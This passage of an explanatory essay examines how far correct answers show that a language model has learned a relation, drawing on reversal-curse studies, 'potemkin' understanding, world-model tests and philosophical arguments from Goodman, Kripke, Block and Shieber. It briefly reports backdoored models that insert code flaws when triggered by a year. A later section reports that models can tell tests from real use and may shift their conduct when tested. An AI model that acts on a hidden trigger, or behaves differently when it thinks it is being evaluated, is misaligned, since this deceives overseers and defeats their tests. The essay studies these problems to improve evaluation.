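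Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. They took 1,573 pairs in which GPT-4 had correctly named a celebrity's parent, then asked it to name the parent's child. GPT-4 gave the celebrity's name at least once in ten tries for only 33% of the pairs. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid talking about private individuals. And when GPT-4 replies "I don't know", its answers are incomplete but don't contradict each other.

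### What later work found about reversal

Later experiments confirmed that models reverse facts given in the prompt more reliably than facts learned in training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, a model got 1% of reverse questions right after ordinary further training and 100% with the facts in the prompt. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found the same general pattern, though further training sometimes let a model reverse a fact that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

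Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that the usual design of language models doesn't rule out learning an inverse. They represented each person and relation by a single symbol instead of a name made of several pieces. They trained models on some facts in both directions and others in only one, then tested them on the missing directions. The reciprocal of the correct answer's rank averaged between 0.81 and 0.98. Wang and Sun suggest that with ordinary names, a model fails to connect a person in its input with the same person as a possible answer.

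Other researchers changed the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, keeping names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each fact and trained models to restore them. On Berglund's invented celebrities, BERT-large then answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B 45.0%, while a model with ordinary training got almost none right. But when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, both scores fell to zero. The models had to practise predicting the name from the rest of the fact, as the reverse question requires.

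Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't find a consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, although a more complicated link is possible. A tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that the models had learned the inverse.

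Current models still do worse on reverse questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the passage leading up to it, then asked about the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the facts in the first test. But when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to answer all four questions reliably for 25% to 33% of the facts.

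The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but this disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice versions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the facts but can't always recall them. The options may also let a model turn a reverse question into a direct one. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model that sees Oasis among the options can recall where Oasis first played and check whether the club matches. Reasoning may help in a similar way, by letting the model think of candidates and check each one. In the study, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall without it.

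A model's failure to reverse a stored fact is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't learned the relation. A better test is to state an invented fact in the prompt and ask about it in both directions.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

A definition also commits a system to further answers. A slant rhyme is a relation between two words that almost rhyme, so anyone who can explain the term should be able to tell whether a given pair is an example. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. When they had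 to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper doubles this figure to 0.55, so that guessing scores 1.)

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then answered that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures "potemkins", after the fake villages that were only façades.

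Their main argument is about when a test designed for people is valid for a model. An exam can't include every question about a concept, but it doesn't have to, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so one or two questions will reveal it. Let F be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, including the correct one, f*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

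any f in F that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself.

The definition covers only interpretations in F. Exam writers choose the questions in S to rule out the wrong rules people tend to follow, but a model may follow a different rule that gives right answers on S and wrong answers elsewhere. The exam is therefore valid for models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

This argument doesn't depend on the failure rates, which are harder to interpret. People might fail the tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this objection with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they report no human scores. Some tasks also had extra requirements. A model might have to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". Others called for judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows "naive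 cynicism". The answer key followed the majority of three psychologists, but people who can define the term might well disagree about the post.

Another objection is that a correct definition alone is too weak a test of whether a system has learned a concept. The researchers therefore also required several correct classifications before counting a concept as passed, but performance on further questions improved only modestly.

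They also checked whether the models were consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. Claude 3.5 was inconsistent about 30% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 2%. But the two models had almost the same error rate, about 24%, in the earlier classification task, which used examples from other sources. A consistency check that exposed Claude's difficulties would therefore have largely missed DeepSeek's.

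In a broader version of this check, models wrote and answered their own questions and then marked the answers. Claude wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept this answer when marking. The contradiction reveals an error without an answer key, but doesn't show whether the error is in the answer or the marking.

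### Two routes to the same corner

Some relations hold between places or situations, and a system may learn about them only through sequences of moves. Imagine a small town with six corners and a two-way street between each pair of neighbours:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | **E** | **F** |

A driver who starts at A can reach E by going east and then south, or south and then east. Since both routes end at the same corner, the same turns must be possible afterwards. Routes that end at different corners should allow different turns. For example, a driver can go south from B but not from E.

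Suppose a system always predicts that the car will turn back the way it came. If all streets are two-way, this turn is always legal, so the system scores 100% on a test of whether its predicted turn is legal. But it allows only north after "east, south" and only west after "south, east", although both routes end at E. It also makes the same prediction at B and E if the car reached both by going east. The system can pass the test without a map because the test requires only one legal turn, whereas a map determines all of them.

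*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns these two requirements into tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. The continuations have to be long enough to reveal a difference. In a simplified Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high and no winner, the rule "every column is open" ignores the board but still gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because it fails only once a column is full.

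The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
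| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The next-turn scores are rounded, as no model was perfect. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when random detours replaced just 1% of its turns, the share of its rides that stayed on real streets fell from 99% to 69%. Detours affected the random-walk model much less, and 74% of its rides were still valid when detours replaced three quarters of the turns. But the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk model's routes included impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the models were far from having learned Manhattan's street map.

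Language models showed a similar contrast on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but scored only 0.21 for treating different clues the same way when they allowed the same arrangements.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the conclusion about the random-walk model. They examined its activations and found an accurate map of the intersections and most of the streets. They also showed that the model uses this map, since changing the position stored in the activations changed where the model went. They attribute the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position on long, unusual rides.

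Beckmann and colleagues' account also explains the poor compression score. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair they could read the correct corner from the activations after both routes. The failures came later, when the continuations led into difficult rides. Moving the destination further away while keeping the two routes the same lowered compression from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still represented the correct corner almost every time.

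The model's answers were inconsistent, but this didn't show that its map was wrong. The same may not be true of the two models trained on shortest routes, which also did badly at telling situations apart and failed after only a few detours.

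## How much can a finite set of correct answers establish?

A perfect score on a random sample of questions limits how often a system is likely to be wrong on questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show which rule produced the answers. To conclude more, the tester has to assume something about the system, such as a limit on its size or memory.

### Three hundred correct answers

Suppose a system gets a share p of the questions it meets in use wrong. It then answers n randomly drawn questions correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect score, the tester looks for the p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

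(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If all 300 answers are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

A rival rule can easily stay below that limit. For example, a system might be asked which of two whole numbers below a million is larger, or whether they are equal. If it compares only the thousands, it correctly ranks 640,118 above 417,208 but answers "equal" for 417,208 and 417,950. Two random numbers fall in the same thousand once in 1,000 times, so the rule is wrong on about 0.1% of pairs and passes all 300 items with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. A tester would need about 3,000 random items to catch it with 95% probability, but a tester who suspected the rule could catch it with a single item that compares two different numbers in the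 same thousand.

The limit also applies only to questions like those in the sample. A power company might use this system to compare each household's meter reading with last month's. For a household that used 250 units a month, both readings would be in the same thousand about three months out of four, so a rule that was right 99.9% of the time in the test would be wrong about 75% of the time in use.

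If 300 test items consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 items would, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 10%. Readers also need to know how the tester chose the items. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared the system for. The transcript looks just like an honest one, but it provides no evidence about how the system would answer other questions.

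### Rules that fit every answer so far

The thousands rule fails on pairs that a tester could have drawn, but some rival rules agree with the relation on every question asked so far. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example. Every emerald examined so far is green. Suppose we call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for the first emerald examined after that date.

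According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that we can learn from past cases only if we separate predicates that we may extend to new cases from those that we may not. Which rules are simple depends on the language, so a preference for simple rules would separate the predicates differently in different languages. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it in far more predictions.

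Such a preference helps a tester only if the system's training favours the same rules that people find natural, which is not guaranteed. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Testing with only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem.

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein gives an arithmetical version of the problem. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Testing 68 + 57 would distinguish the two, since addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5, but a version of quaddition with a threshold above 68 would also give 125.

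Kripke's main question was what makes it true that the person meant addition all along, since their past answers don't. A preference for simple rules is a reason to expect 125 as the next answer, but it doesn't explain what makes meaning addition different from meaning quaddition. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) considers Goodman's solution alongside this problem and remarks that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to it.

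### A limit on size

In 1956, Edward Moore proved a related result about machines with a finite number of internal states. An input moves such a machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but behave differently in a further experiment.

A box has one button and a lamp that has stayed off for 1,000 presses. The lamp may never light, or the box may count the presses and light the lamp on the next one. But a box that counts needs a separate state for each number. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most 1,000 states, it must have returned to an earlier state by now. It can only repeat those states, and the lamp was off in all of them, so the lamp will stay off.

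Moore proved that a limit of this kind also works for machines with several inputs, if the experimenter can move the machine from any state to any other. A finite experiment can then determine how the machine will respond to every series of inputs.

Testing every possible prompt is impractical for a language model because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

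### A limit on memory

In the preface to the book that contained Moore's paper, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) developed this idea into an argument about the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person by text and tries to tell which is which.

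Block imagines programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. A machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with what the judge has typed so far, and gives the next line. Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any test of up to an hour.

Nobody could build such a list. Block estimates that it would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but the size of the list matters a great deal to a tester, who deals with systems that exist.

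Shieber uses this to restore the inference, in two steps. The first goes from a sample to all possible inputs, and it tolerates some mistakes. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible inputs, the probability that it gets more than 75% of k random ones right is below

e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs. The second step is about storage. A machine that relies on stored replies needs a separate entry for each possible conversation, and the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible texts roughly doubles with each character and passes 10²⁰⁰ at around 670 characters, or 140 words. A machine with nothing but stored replies would therefore fail within a minute.

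In *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* (2014), Shieber shortened the estimate by allowing for communication time. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the new limit at a few seconds. Turing may have had a similar answer in mind. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes a reading of his 1952 radio remarks as a reply to memorizing machines that relies on the practical limits of storage.

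Correct answers can't rule out a memorized table if the table is small enough to store. A table of capitals has only about 195 entries. A table for "is larger than" with numbers below a million would need 10¹² answers of one bit each, or 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. With numbers of up to 20 digits, it would need 10⁴⁰ answers, far more than all the world's computers could store, so correct answers to 300 random pairs of such numbers rule out a table.

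A storage limit doesn't rule out a compact rival rule. A system that padded each number to 20 digits with zeros and compared only the first three digits would need almost no memory and would still pass 300 random items about 74% of the time. Block also suggests a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. Such combinations are a more realistic worry than a complete table, and a storage limit does little to exclude them.

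### Several tests with different artefacts

Psychologists have a way to handle rival rules that they can't list in advance. In Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account of construct validity, a test of anxiety gets its meaning from a network of predictions about how its scores relate to other observations. These include other signs of anxiety and things that should be unrelated to it, such as vocabulary. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory of anxiety is wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

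The same reasoning applies to "capital of". A system may be able to pass an analogy test by association, a fill-in-the-blank test by guessing from a name, and a test about an invented country by copying the nearest town. With only one of these shortcuts, it would do well on one test and badly on the other two. If a system does well on all three, explaining its success without the relation requires a separate shortcut for each. This argument holds only if each test needs a different shortcut. For example, a system could pass three tests that all use France, Italy and Japan by naming each country's most famous city.

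In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design in which researchers measure each of several properties by each of several methods. Suppose many models take a yes-or-no test and a multiple-choice test on each of two relations, "capital of" and "is larger than". If the two "capital of" tests correlate at 0.8 and the two yes-or-no tests at 0.3, the scores mostly reflect the relation being tested. If those correlations are reversed, the scores mostly reflect how well each model handles the format.

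Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this design to 56 existing benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure and compared how the models ranked on them. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly, which may mean that they define a concept such as bias differently. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks in the same group. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranked the models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias measure that companies report for new commercial models.

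They also found that tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as much as tests of the same capability did. This is weaker evidence that the tests fail to separate those capabilities, because the open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which raises all the correlations. A correlation across 53 models also can't show which rule one particular model follows, so testing a single system requires giving it several different tests.

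In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 reviewers chose articles from 46,114 at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only about half of the chosen articles gave evidence of construct validity. The review also reports how common particular safeguards were.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
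| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested concepts. The fourth row matters most for the 3/n limit, which is valid only if the items are a random sample of some population. Only 7.0% of the articles relied on random sampling alone. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a student can solve problems with awkward numbers. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

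### Answers that depend on being tested

Sampling also assumes that a system treats a test item as it would treat the same question in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that leading models, when asked, do much better than chance at telling whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. It also cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. Asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. These rates don't include false alarms, so a model that called everything a test would score 100%. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A tester who only searched the answers for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

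Awareness of being tested can change what a model does. In one 2025 experiment, researchers changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of an alignment test, which would let a model give the answer the tester hopes for. This evidence is about conduct, and a model has little reason to change a factual answer, such as the capital of Australia, because it is being tested. The risk is greater with a relation like "is more harmful than", where a correct answer may show only that the model can identify what the tester expects. Testers can reduce this risk by taking items from real use and keeping their original form.

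### What the internals can add

Looking inside a system can expose some rival rules immediately, since anyone who opened Block's machine would find the list of conversations. It can also reveal distinctions that a system doesn't mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probing classifiers trained on six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, the best classifier rated a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

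But such a classifier may itself have learned a rival rule. If the test prompts are longer or tidier than the others, it could separate them by length or style. Even if the model represents the difference between a test and real use, its answers may not depend on that representation. Researchers can check this by changing or disabling parts of the model, as they did with the vision-language models that matched pictures by relation, but only for the inputs they try. They must still generalise from a sample, although knowing the mechanism can help them choose which inputs to test next.

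Kripke's problem also applies to machines. If a calculator gives 5 for 68 + 57, it may be adding incorrectly, or it may be correctly computing Kripke's "quus" function, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. An engineer can trace every wire and predict every answer, but can't tell which it is doing without some view of what the calculator is supposed to do.

### Is consistent success all that "learned" means?

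Shieber explains the disagreement by comparing a bad cold with fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school, because having a cold means having the germ as well as the symptoms. But if he has spoken perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency, because speaking like that is fluency. The question is whether having learned a relation is more like having a cold or being fluent in Italian.

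Block's argument supports the comparison with a cold. He describes a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block doesn't require a system to work as people do, and would accept that Martians with quite different mental processes were intelligent, as long as their answers didn't just echo someone else's intelligence.

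*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that if Block's machine lacks intelligence, it is because of its linguistic behaviour and not its internal processes. Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't strictly prove intelligence, but he argues that no such machine could pass even a short test in the physical universe.

The behavioural view is easy to accept for "capital of". Most people learned their capitals from a list, and nobody would deny that they learned them. The view is harder to accept for "is larger than", because a person who has learned that relation can compare numbers that no list contains. A defender can reply that consistent success includes success on those numbers. Both sides then expect the same answers and disagree only about whether it matters how a system produces them.

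The disagreement also arises in ordinary testing when a language model has a web search tool. The model can look up every capital, including one that changed yesterday. On the behavioural view, the model and the search tool together know the capitals, while on Block's view the answers may only repeat what other people wrote on web pages. A tester can leave that question open, but should report whether the search tool was on, because the model may answer differently without it.
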